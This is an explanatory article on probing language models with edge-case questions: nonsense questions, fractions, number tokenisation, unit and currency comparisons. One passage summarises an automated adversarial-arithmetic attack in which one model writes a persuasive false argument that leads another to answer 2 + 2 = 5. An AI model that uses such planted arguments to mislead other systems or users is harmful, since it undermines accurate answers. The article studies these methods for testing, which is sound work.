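# Testing language models with edge-case questions: fractions, mixed units and currencies, and questions that have no answer

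## What an edge-case question is and how the practice began

An edge-case question is one that a tester designs to be unusual, so that a habitual way of answering gives a wrong or senseless reply. An example is "What is 3 feet plus 50 centimetres?" Most sums of this form only require adding the two numbers, but here that gives 53, which is wrong in either unit. Converting the feet first gives about 141 centimetres. Since 2020, researchers, bloggers and AI companies have tested language models with edge-case questions that contain amounts written as fractions, mix units or currencies, or have no answer. They aim to find where a model replies confidently when it should convert the amounts, qualify its answer, ask for clarification or decline to answer.

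### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a program that continues text. It has learned from a very large body of writing to estimate which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next. It picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. The text it starts from is the prompt, which may be a question alone or a question preceded by instructions and worked examples.

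The program usually picks each token partly by chance, which testers call sampling. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti (2020) asked OpenAI's model GPT-3 for the 40th president of the United States and looked at the probabilities behind its reply. The model answered "Ronald Reagan", but it gave "George" a 5.87% chance of being the first word. If the program drew words in proportion to such probabilities, about one reply in seventeen would start with "George". A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. Sabeti kept it at zero, where the program always takes the most likely token. At higher settings, the same question can get different replies.

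The original GPT-3 was not trained to answer people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They first hired contractors to write good replies to thousands of prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model replies to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team tuned the first model to produce replies that the second would score highly. Contractors preferred the replies of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had about a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). InstructGPT still sometimes accepted a false premise, which is something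 untrue that a question takes for granted. More recent reasoning models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before the final answer.

### The terms

A question is unanswerable if no single correct answer follows from what is given and known. An example is "What have I got in my pocket?", which Sabeti also put to GPT-3. A nonsense question is an unanswerable question that is grammatical but whose terms don't combine into anything that could be answered.

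A control question is an ordinary answerable question that differs in one respect from the edge-case question it is matched to. "How many eyes does a chicken have?" is a control for "How many eyes does a foot have?" Researchers pair the questions to find out what caused a failure. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) made controls for *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that probe popular misconceptions, by changing one to three words of a question. GPT-3 said that fortune cookies originated in China, which they graded false, but it correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. The two questions have the same form, so the form probably did not cause the error.

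A model abstains when it declines to answer because the question does not allow an answer. Asked for the square root of a banana, for example, it might reply, "I have no comment." A model pushes back when it tells the user what is wrong with the question, as in "a banana is not a number, so it has no square root."

The difference is easiest to see when several models answer the same question. Ouyang and colleagues had asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it replied that there were "many theories and ideas" about this. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) compares that reply with three others. Alpaca explained that eating socks is an important part of mindfulness. OpenAI's Davinci-003 said the practice was neither necessary nor recommended. Dromedary, which the paper introduces, replied that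 it was unable to provide an answer. It used almost the same sentence to refuse a request for shoplifting tips, so a user could not tell from the wording whether the sock question was senseless or forbidden.

Pushback can go wrong too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, a model told the user "you must have misunderstood", and then added that people post pictures of themselves eating socks to mock new-age ideals, which looks like an invention of its own. (The same paper warns that OpenAI probably picked the InstructGPT samples to display poor behaviour, so nobody should rank the models on this one question.)

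### Lacker's questions to GPT-3, July 2020

People began putting such questions to large language models within weeks of GPT-3's release to its first outside users. Kevin Lacker (2020), a software engineer with early access, asked in his blog post *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* how close the model came to passing for a human in conversation.

GPT-3 needed a prompt to establish the question-and-answer format, so he began every session with the default one that OpenAI suggested. It contained five questions with answers, all written by people. A year later, Lin and colleagues also took their default prompt from OpenAI, with minor formatting changes, but it differed from his in one relevant way.

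| Example in the prompt | Lacker, July 2020 | Lin and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy | 78 years | 78 years |
| US president in 1955 | Eisenhower | Eisenhower |
| His party | Republican | Republican |
| President before George W. Bush | Bill Clinton | not in the prompt |
| Winner of the 1995 World Series | Atlanta Braves | not in the prompt |
| Square root of banana | not in the prompt | "I have no comment" |
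| How a telescope works | not in the prompt | lenses or mirrors focus light |
| Site of the 1992 Olympics | not in the prompt | Barcelona |

Every example in the 2020 prompt is a sensible question with a plain factual answer, and none shows the answerer declining to answer. A program that continues text in the pattern it finds is therefore likely to give another plain factual answer, whatever the question.

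GPT-3 did well on ordinary questions. It said that a giraffe has two eyes and a frog has four legs, that Thomas Jefferson was president in 1801, that Toledo is in the northwest corner of Ohio, and that Capablanca took the world chess title from Lasker. Lacker supposed that some web page mentions a giraffe's eyes, and that to stump the model he would need facts too mundane for anyone to have written down. So he asked which of two objects is heavier. GPT-3 got four of five pairs right, but it said that a pencil is heavier than a toaster.

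That near miss led him to ask GPT-3 about things "that no normal human would ever talk about". It said that his foot has two eyes and that the sun and a blade of grass have one each, though it correctly gave a spider eight. It also said that there are three bonks in a quoit and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When he asked at the end whether it understood these questions, it said that it did.

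Lacker took the replies as a sign that GPT-3 couldn't quite call a question nonsense or say "I don't know". But his questions were of more than one kind. The one about how many eyes a blade of grass has does have a correct answer, zero, which GPT-3 got wrong. The one about how many rainbows it takes to jump to seventeen has no correct answer, because seventeen isn't a place. His history questions rest on a false premise. Asked who was president of the United States in 1600, GPT-3 named Queen Elizabeth I, and for 1700 it named William Penn. Lacker found these wrong answers fascinating because each person held power over a related territory at about that time. He also asked who won the World Series in 2021, 2022 and 2023, before those games had been played, and GPT-3 answered the Yankees each time. Those three questions now have answers, so a tester who reuses an old list of unanswerable questions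 has to check that they are still unanswerable.

He cautioned that the model's behaviour can change drastically with the prompt, and that his own prompt contained no nonsense questions. Others soon found that a prompt with a few examples could get GPT-3 to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Marcus and Davis (2020), two prominent critics of such models, also tested the model by hand that summer and reported problems in every domain of reasoning they tried. They had no access of their own, so a colleague ran the examples for them, and they acknowledged that the sample was small.

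### Hofstadter and Bender, June 2022

The questions reached a much wider audience when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published some in The Economist. His article, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), argues against people who thought machine consciousness was near, and bases its argument on nine exchanges he and his colleague David Bender had with GPT-3.

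Most of the nine ask for a number, a date or a reason that cannot exist. GPT-3 dated the second transport of the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt to October 2016 and, when they swapped the two, the second transport of Egypt across the bridge to 13 October 2017. It reported that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. It put about 1,000 pieces of sound in a typical cumulonimbus cloud, and had a violin break into four parts under a falling jelly bean. President Obama, it explained, lacks a prime number of friends because he is not a prime number. The world record for walking across the English Channel came out at 18 hours and 33 minutes. (That last question is less absurd than it looks, since a man walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in 2015.)

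Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He concluded that its fluent prose drew on an enormous quantity of absorbed text and had no concepts behind it. When that text contained nothing relevant to a question, such as one about salt falling on the Andromeda galaxy, he thought the system babbled without realising it. He said most users missed this because they asked questions whose answers were already in public text. He allowed that a future system combining language with perception and physical action might come to recognise absurd inputs.

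This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine exchanges, particularly as Hofstadter doesn't report the prompt, the settings, or how many odd questions GPT-3 handled sensibly. Sejnowski (2022), in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, asked GPT-3 two of the questions again after a one-line prompt that described a highly intelligent question-answering bot. This time GPT-3 gave the Channel record as 10 hours and 33 minutes and said the bridge had crossed Egypt in 1978. The figures changed from one session to the next, so GPT-3 had not stored them as facts and was only supplying the kind of figure each question asked for. When Sejnowski added a line telling the model to reply "Nonsense" to nonsense, it did so for both questions.

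Experts disagreed about what to make of this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was corresponding with several of them that June, recalled in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022) that Hofstadter, Pinker, Marcus and Davis were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Hofstadter changed his view within about a year. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to a podcast interview from June 2023. In a passage that readers there discussed, he said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of a network whose signals run in only one direction, and added, "that just shows that I'm naive."

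### How this differs from automated attacks

Automated attacks also make models fail at simple questions, and people often call both these attacks and edge-case questions "adversarial". In an automated attack, a program searches for a string of text that disrupts the model when added to an ordinary question.

Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, did this with one-digit sums. They asked one model to write an argument for a false conclusion such as 2 + 2 = 5, then put the argument before the sum and gave both to a second model. They kept the argument if the second model gave the wrong total, and generated another if it didn't. The second step of one successful argument was to set 4 equal to 5. They found successful attacks on every model they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

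Some other search methods produce strings that look like noise. The text inserted here is readable English, so readability alone can't distinguish these prompts from edge-case questions. The difference is the source of the difficulty. "What is 2 + 2?" is an ordinary question, and only the inserted text makes it hard. An edge-case question has nothing inserted and is hard because of what it asks. A careful person can either work out the answer or say what is wrong with the question.

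Hand-written questions can still be chosen to be hard for a particular model. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without filtering them this way. Failure rates on the first group partly reflect how its questions were selected.

### Two things a tester may want to know

An edge-case question can test whether the model is able to do a task. Lacker asked GPT-3 what number comes before 1,000, and it correctly answered "nine hundred and ninety-nine". For the number before 10,000, it answered "nine thousand and ninety-nine", which sounds like the first answer but is 900 too low. The second question was as valid as the first, so the error was a failure at the task.

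Edge-case questions also test whether a model notices when a task cannot be done. BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions that use real professional terminology, measures only this, because there is nothing to compute. Arena (2026), the organisation behind it, counts a reply as clear pushback when the model identifies the question as incoherent and declines to engage.

A model can correctly classify a question as sensible and still answer it wrongly. Sabeti mainly wanted to find out whether GPT-3 could distinguish sensible questions from nonsense, but he also tracked whether its answers were right, to see if the two were correlated. GPT-3 correctly treated "Can I walk to Mars?" as a sensible question, but answered yes. Sums that mix currencies often test both abilities at once. To handle a question about adding 20 dollars and 20 euros, a model must be able to convert between currencies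 and detect that the exchange rate is missing.

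## Fractions and fractional amounts

A fraction uses two whole numbers to express one quantity, and that quantity usually has other written forms. For example, one quarter can be written as 1/4, 0.25 or 25%. A model that handles each written number separately gets questions about fractions wrong, even though they look like ordinary arithmetic.

### What the questions ask

In the simplest item, the model has to write the same quantity in another form, such as 1/4 as a decimal. The correct answer, 0.25, requires division, while copying the digits gives 1.4. *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this task in which a model converts numbers to words or words to numbers. ChatGPT did worse on the hardest set, which had 200 fractions and 200 decimals, than on the easier sets of whole numbers.

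Other items ask for a sum or an ordering. For 1/2 + 1/3, the right answer is 5/6. The typical wrong answer is 2/5, which comes from adding the numerators and adding the denominators. This can't be right, because 2/5 is less than 1/2. A question can also mix fractions and decimals, as in "Which is larger, 3/8 or 0.4?" A model has to convert both numbers to the same form to compare them. Since 3/8 is 0.375, the answer is 0.4.

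Some amounts must also be whole. "How many pupils make up exactly a third of a class of 20?" has no answer, because 20 divided by 3 is 6⅔. A good reply points this out and may add that 7 is the nearest whole number. The typical wrong reply is "6.67 pupils", which is the correct quotient but an impossible number of children. If the question leaves out "exactly", the reply "7" is harder to grade, since the user may only want a rough figure. The same question about a class of 21, where the answer is 7, makes a good control.

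### How a model reads a number

Language models receive numbers as tokens, and *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares how different models split long numbers. GPT-2 splits them irregularly. Llama 2 gives every digit its own token, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 group up to three digits at a time, starting from the left. Grouping this way splits 1128 into "112" and "8", and 11280 into "112" and "80". The token "112" therefore stands for 112 tens in the first number and 112 hundreds in the second, and the model has to infer which from how many digits follow. When Yang and colleagues trained small models from scratch, those with one digit per token learned addition and multiplication best.

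Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from a pattern in language models' wrong answers. When models get 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, they are more likely to answer 633 or 823, which each have one wrong digit and are off by 200 and 10. A program that stored each number as a rough quantity would tend to make smaller errors, such as 831 or 834. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

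They then looked inside the model with probes. A probe is a small formula, fitted to examples, that estimates some fact from the values a model computes as it processes text. Their probes represented each digit *t* as the point (cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10)) on a circle, so 9 sits next to 0. They fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. The probes recovered every digit for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The same method in other number bases mostly reached 20% or less, and reading the whole value at once worked for under 1%. Mistral uses one token per digit and Llama 3 uses a single token for each number up to 999, so the way a model splits numbers into tokens probably doesn't explain the pattern.

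Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses these circles by moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 to the digit and ignores any carry. Moving the 7 in 375, for example, should give 325. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a close one in about half. An edit that treated the number as a single quantity produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, though Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also represent the number in other ways. They tested only whole numbers and left fractions to future work.

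Later research found that models also encode the rough size of numbers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Probes on seven small open models picked the larger number more than 90% of the time, but the models themselves answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. Two of them almost always named the second number. Further training on such questions raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, scored 94% without that training.

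In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the logarithm of a number's size accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in how models represented different numbers, while its digit count accounted for 8% to 15%. A digit count carries less information than the digits themselves, so this result qualifies Levy and Geva's but doesn't overturn it.

Training text can also bias the digits a model produces. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that six open models favoured small digits, which are more common in text, even on tasks where every digit was equally likely to be correct. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that models judge how similar two numbers are partly by their values and partly by the characters used to write them, since a string such as 911 may be a quantity or a label.

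### Number Cookbook, 2024

Yang and colleagues wanted to test number handling separately from the reasoning in a word problem. They combined 17 operations from Chinese school curricula, including addition, finding the larger of two numbers and converting to a decimal, with four number forms (whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation). They dropped pairs that make no sense, such as finding the third digit of a fraction, which left 41 tasks. They generated 1,000 questions for each task at each number length.

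One study tested eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen2, and told them to answer directly, without showing working or using tools. GPT-4o added whole numbers of up to four digits with nearly 100% accuracy and decimals of that length with about 90%. Even the better models averaged below 20% on fractions and scientific notation of the same length.

Fractions require much longer arithmetic, so that result doesn't necessarily show a failure to understand them. To add *a*/*b* and *c*/*d*, a model has to compute (*ad* + *bc*)/*bd* and then divide out any common factor. With four-digit numbers, this takes three large multiplications, an addition and a search for common factors before the model can write the first digit of the answer, which few people could do in their heads. The test left out one-digit numbers and some two-digit ones, so its scores are little evidence of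 how models handle 1/2 + 1/3, though Yang and colleagues do mention models getting 8/7 + 3/5 wrong (the answer is 61/35). The grading was also strict. The prompt specified fractions in lowest terms and the main score required an exact match, so 2/4 would count as wrong where the answer was 1/2.

They then tried to improve a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In one version, they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples from all the tasks. In another, they trained it to carry out a written procedure, with a short program in the prompt and every intermediate step in the reply. The scores for multiplying two fractions show what each change did:

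| Model and method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 53% | 20% | 0% |
| Qwen2-72B, direct answer | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, direct answer | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to follow a procedure | 93% | 88% | reply too long |

Fine-tuning brought the small model level with GPT-4o on this task and past it on some others. Yang and colleagues concluded that many of the failures came from a lack of varied numbers in training. But performance still collapsed as the numbers got longer, even after fine-tuning. Writing out the steps helped far more, although each answer took about 17 times as long and the procedure for four-digit fractions exceeded the 2,000-token limit. The experimenters chose that limit, and current reasoning models often write much more.

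### Newer models on the same tasks

The Number Cookbook scores above are for models that are now two years old. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, August 2026), a survey, reran the tasks on three newer model families. It reports the share of exactly correct answers on shorter and longer numbers, and tests Gemini 3 at its minimum and high reasoning settings.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
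|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Long numbers are still a problem for models that answer with little reasoning. More reasoning removes most of the problem but uses about 21 times as many tokens per question. On shorter numbers, high reasoning lowered Gemini's score by six points. Xu and colleagues found a larger drop in 2024, when ChatGPT converted English number words to digits with 100% accuracy if asked directly but 68% if told to think step by step.

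These averages cover all four number forms, so they don't show how well the models handle fractions. I would also treat them with care because Ni counts 44 tasks where Yang and colleagues count 41, and credits Number Cookbook to the wrong authors. The survey also labels the longer numbers as outside the models' training range, but only the companies can know this for commercial models. The gain from reasoning fits what Yang and colleagues found with written procedures, so I trust the direction of that result more than the exact percentages.

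### 9.11 and 9.9

In 2024, several leading models answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. The right answer is 9.9, because 0.90 is more than 0.11.

Ni attributes the error to tokens. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", so it may compare 11 with 9. This is plausible, but the survey does not test it, and the Number Cookbook results suggest it isn't the whole cause. Llama 2, which reads every digit separately, picked the larger of two short decimals only 44% of the time. Context may also contribute, since 9.11 comes after 9.9 when software releases and book sections are numbered.

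When Yang and colleagues put five worked examples before the question, Qwen2-7B's accuracy on short decimals rose from 68% to 100%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 70% to 88%. Some of that gain may come from the examples showing what an answer should look like, but a model that reaches 100% after five examples could already compare these decimals.

More recent evidence suggests that short comparisons have become easy. Yuchi and colleagues report in a footnote that models compared two numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, though they don't list the pairs. Ni still presents 9.11 against 9.9 as a current failure, but the survey's own tests measure how long decimals can get before accuracy drops below 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 handled much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3. In 2026, testers are likely to learn more from long decimals or mixed notation than from 9.11 and 9.9, a pair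 that has circulated for two years and may be in training text.

### School problems with rewritten numbers

Number Cookbook uses arithmetic problems with no story around them. Another approach takes a school word problem and changes only how its numbers look. Many such problems use only convenient whole numbers. In one from GSM8K, a widely used set, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72 clips.

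*GSM-Plus* (2024) describes a way to produce variants in bulk. GPT-4 receives a problem, its answer and a description of the change to make, with instructions to edit as little as possible and keep a single numerical answer. GPT-4 then solves the new problem. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a Bangla version, explains that the change concerning fractions may turn 2 into 2.0 or 1/2 into 0.5. In one of its problems, a shirt takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white. The variant replaces "half as many" with "0.5 times as many". The answer to both is 3 bolts, so if a model solves only the original, the likely cause is the way the number is written.

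The rewriting needs care when the objects can't be divided. If Natalia had sold 47 clips in April, half as many would be 23.5, and the arithmetic problem would become a question about an impossible amount. A model that objected would be right, but a grader expecting a total of 70.5 would mark it wrong.

For newer models, the closest results come from GSM-Symbolic, which changes the values in school math problems but not their form. In Ni's tests, GPT-5.4 solved 96.8% of these problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.7%, and Gemini 3 solved 78.2% with high reasoning and 26.4% with minimal reasoning. Some of these figures are hard to believe, because Ni puts frontier models above 95% on the original GSM8K, and Claude scored ten points higher when the problems had an extra clause, which should make them harder. A fault in how the test extracted answers could produce such results. GPT-5.4's score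 is still good evidence that a current model can solve these problems after their numbers change.

### The bus problem

In a well-known school problem, 1,128 soldiers must travel in army buses that each hold 36. Dividing gives 31 remainder 12. The number of buses must be whole, and 31 would leave 12 soldiers behind, so they need 32.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American pupils, gave this problem to 13-year-olds in the early 1980s. About 70% did the division correctly, but only 23% answered 32. Another 29% answered "31 remainder 12", and 18% answered 31. Most of the pupils who divided correctly didn't consider what their result meant for the number of buses.

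Number Cookbook tests the whole-number quotient and the remainder in separate tasks. In 2024, small models did badly on the quotient when they had to answer directly. On the shortest numbers, which include pairs the size of 1,128 and 36, Llama 3.1 8B scored 19% and Qwen2-7B 22%. A model that can write out a long division should do much better. But even a perfect score on both tasks would not show whether a model rounds up when the question asks for a number of buses. In Ni's results, GPT-5.4 had the lowest scores on bare numbers and the highest on school problems, which is another reason not to infer performance on one from the other.

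A tester who wants to know whether a model rounds sensibly can keep the division and change the situation:

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| How many 36-seat buses do 1,128 soldiers need? | 32 |
| How many of those buses can they fill completely? | 31 |
| If they fill each bus in turn, how many ride in the last one? | 12 |
| If 36 tanks share 1,128 litres equally, how much does each hold? | 31⅓ litres |

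A model that has memorised the bus problem, or that always rounds up, will get the first question right and at least one of the others wrong. Changing 1,128 to 1,116 gives a control question with no remainder, whose answer is 31 buses.

### Whole-number bias in pupils and models

Education researchers have studied similar mistakes in children for decades. They call the habit of applying what is true of whole numbers to fractions and decimals "whole-number bias". *Sharing a unit, measuring a length* (2026), which sets out a way of teaching fractions over eight school years, lists two common forms. Pupils read a fraction as two separate whole numbers, or they think that a larger denominator makes a larger fraction, so that 1/8 would be larger than 1/4. In the proposed lessons, pupils compare lengths on a bar and place each fraction at one point on a number line.

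*MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) collects 101 documented mistakes of this general type across school mathematics, each written as a small program. The errors it describes include 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and the belief that 0.29 is larger than 0.3 because 29 is larger than 3. The second is the same mistake as putting 9.11 above 9.9.

Models resemble pupils mostly in the answers they give. A pupil who adds the numerators and denominators of fractions separately tends to do so every time, which is why Chen and colleagues can write the mistake as a program. The model errors that Levy and Geva found look more like a slip in one digit, and a few examples in the prompt removed many of the decimal errors in Number Cookbook. A pupil who understands common denominators can also use the same method on four-digit fractions, given paper and patience, whereas GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 53% on two-digit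 fractions to zero on four-digit ones when it had to answer directly.

Models also have difficulty reproducing a pupil's faulty reasoning. Chen and colleagues showed nine models one wrong answer from a simulated pupil and asked what the pupil would answer to a differently worded problem. The models solved 66% of the problems correctly themselves but predicted the pupil's answer only 40% of the time. The team also described the mistake in words to three of the larger models and asked them to apply it, which they did in only 47.5% of cases.

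## Mixed units and mixed currencies

To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a model must use both the numbers and the units, along with a conversion factor. Conversion factors for lengths and weights never change, so a model can learn them from its training text, but exchange rates change daily, and the question often leaves them out.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

The exact way to compare two lengths in different units is to convert one into the unit of the other. 1.2 m is 120 cm, so it is longer than 110 cm. A shortcut is to compare the numbers and the units separately and go with whichever difference seems bigger. This works for most pairs, such as 3 m and 2 cm, where 3 m has both the larger number and the larger unit. But 110 cm has a much larger number than 1.2 m and a much smaller unit, and these differences nearly cancel out, so a rough impression isn't enough to tell which length is longer.

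Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, investigated which method better describes what language models do. They measured how close each pair was with this formula:

(log *a* − log *b*) + (log *u* − log *v*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers, *u* and *v* are the sizes of their units in metres, and the logarithms are to base 10. The first bracket compares the numbers and the second compares the units. If the total is positive, the first length is longer. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the brackets come to 1.96 and −2, so the total is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly longer. A total of 0.2 or −0.2 means one length is about 1.6 times the other.

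The experiment used seven open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Five were base models (three sizes of Qwen3 and two of Olmo 3), which have only learned to continue text. The other two were Qwen3 models trained further to follow instructions. The questions covered metric lengths, imperial lengths, metric weights, and two groups that mixed metric with imperial units. A typical prompt was "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m? The answer is", so the model had to answer without first writing out any steps.

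All the models did well when one quantity was much larger than the other, but their accuracy fell sharply as the two got closer in size. Pairs that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder than pairs within one system, and imperial lengths were generally harder than metric ones. Wording had some effect on the smallest base model, which tended to do better when the question spelled out "centimeter" instead of using "cm", and when it asked for the larger quantity instead of the smaller. Testers comparing two kinds of unit should therefore keep the wording the same.

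Errors on nearly equal lengths don't by themselves show that a model takes the shortcut, because a model that converted both lengths only roughly would also make most of its mistakes there.

### Predicting which answer a model prefers

To separate the two explanations, Sasaki and colleagues measured each model's preference, meaning how much more probable it made one answer than the other. They fitted simple linear formulas, each using different information about the pair, to the preferences on 20,000 questions and tested them on 5,000 new ones. The table gives the share of the variation in preference that each formula predicted for the smallest base model and metric lengths. "Nearly equal" means a total between −0.2 and 0.2.

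| Information in the formula | All pairs | Nearly equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference after conversion | 69% | 2% |
| Both lengths on the same scale | 69% | 4% |
| Size of the number difference and of the unit difference | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |
| All the rough cues they tried | 89% | 69% |

The crude information in the fourth row predicts the model's preference better than the exact difference does, even though the exact difference determines the right answer. The gap between the two predictors is largest for nearly equal pairs, where the model makes most of its errors. The other models and unit groups showed the same general pattern.

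The 2% in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a straight line fitted to pairs of every size, which predicts almost no preference when the two quantities in a pair are nearly equal. The line would predict those pairs badly even if the model converted perfectly and was equally sure of every answer.

The 76% is harder to explain if the model converts units exactly. When two metric lengths in different units are nearly equal, the one with the larger number always has the smaller unit. Knowing which length has the larger number doesn't help predict the right answer, but it does predict much of the model's preference. Some of the pairs share a unit, and for those the larger number is correct, so they probably account for part of the 76%.

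### Changing the model's internal state

A formula can predict a model's answers even if the model computes them differently. So Sasaki and colleagues tried to change the answers by editing the model's internal state, as Levy and Geva did with digits.

They first trained a procedure to find one part of that state that corresponds to the number difference and another that corresponds to the unit difference. They then ran the model on a question, replacing the number part with the matching part from a second question and the unit part with the matching part from a third. Suppose the first number in the second question is a thousand times the other, which gives a number difference of 3, and the third question compares centimetres with metres, which gives a unit difference of −2. The total is 1, so the model should now choose the first quantity, whatever it would have chosen before.

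The smallest base model gave the predicted answer in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the edited layer and the training run. Guessing would give 50%. The edits worked best at the end of the second unit, the first point at which the model has read everything it needs. Edits based on the two lengths after conversion to a common scale worked less well than these in every layer reported. They still did better than chance, so the model seems to represent the converted lengths to some extent.

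This is good evidence that the model compares the numbers and the units separately. The evidence that the comparison is rough comes from the errors and from how well the crude cues predict them. Separate comparison is not itself evidence of roughness, because adding the two differences gives the same result as converting first if both are precise.

### What "a bag of heuristics" means

Sasaki and colleagues call their explanation a bag of heuristics, a phrase Nikankin and colleagues used in 2025 for the way models do basic arithmetic. A heuristic here is a rule, such as "choose the larger number" or "choose the larger unit", that helps predict the model's answer but gives the wrong answer for some pairs. Sasaki and colleagues claim that a weighted sum of such rules describes the model's answers better than exact conversion does.

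The team acknowledges that its methods don't identify a unique mechanism inside the model, and that linear formulas may miss rules that interact. The claim also concerns models that answer immediately. When the team gave similar questions to a reasoning version of Qwen3, the model often converted the units explicitly. For 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it wrote that the first is 45.97 mm and chose the second. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also converted, but then just wrote that the second length was tiny, which is a sensible way to treat an easy pair. These are a few sample replies, so they don't measure accuracy.

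A tester can use the shortcut's weakness to design questions:

| Question | Larger number | Larger unit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is longer, 110 cm or 1.2 m? | 110 cm | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| Which is longer, 130 cm or 1.2 m? | 130 cm | 1.2 m | 130 cm |
| Which is longer, 3 m or 2 cm? | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| Which is longer, 1.1 m or 1.2 m? | 1.2 m | same | 1.2 m |

The cues point the same way in the first two questions, but the answers differ, so a model that relies only on which number and which unit are larger must get one of them wrong. The last question is a control. A model that fails it has a problem with decimals, so its failure on the first question would not show whether it can handle units.

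### Changing only the name of the currency

A question can test a model on different currencies without requiring conversion. If a pool holds 120 cubic feet of water and water costs 0.1 per cubic foot, filling it costs 12, whether the price is in dollars or Haitian gourdes. Only the name of the currency changes, so a model that can do the calculation in one currency should be able to do it in the other.

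In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026) made changes of this kind to GSM8K, the set of school word problems from the previous section. They found 1,198 problems that mention something specific to a culture, such as a name, a food or a currency. They rewrote these for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname without changing any numbers. They gave all the versions, including the originals, to 14 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model worked through each problem step by step three times, and they counted a problem as solved only if all three answers were right.

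Most models did slightly worse on the new versions. The average drop across the 14 models ranged from 1.8 percentage points on the Haitian version to 2.5 on the Somali one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 0.3 points on the Haitian version and at most 1.1 on any other. In the detailed results, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium lost 6.3 points on the Solomon Islands version, although the abstract gives the largest drop as 5.9 points, for Llama 3.1 8B.

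The pool problem is their main example of a currency error. They report that almost all the models answered correctly in dollars, but that with gourdes the models answered as if the price were 1 instead of 0.1. In one reply they print, GPT-4o restates the price as "HTG 1 per cubic foot" (HTG is the code for the gourde) and arrives at 120. They don't count how many models made the mistake. They attribute it to the model replacing an unusual price with a more typical one, since prices in gourdes rarely have decimals.

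That may be right, but the example changes more than the currency. The original problem has "$.1" and the Haitian one has "HTG .1", with a space before the decimal point and no zero, so a model could misread the decimal point as stray punctuation. Other rewritten problems also gained odd spaces, such as ". 75" for ".75". Comparing "USD 0.10" with "HTG 0.10" would be a better test, because only the currency code would differ.

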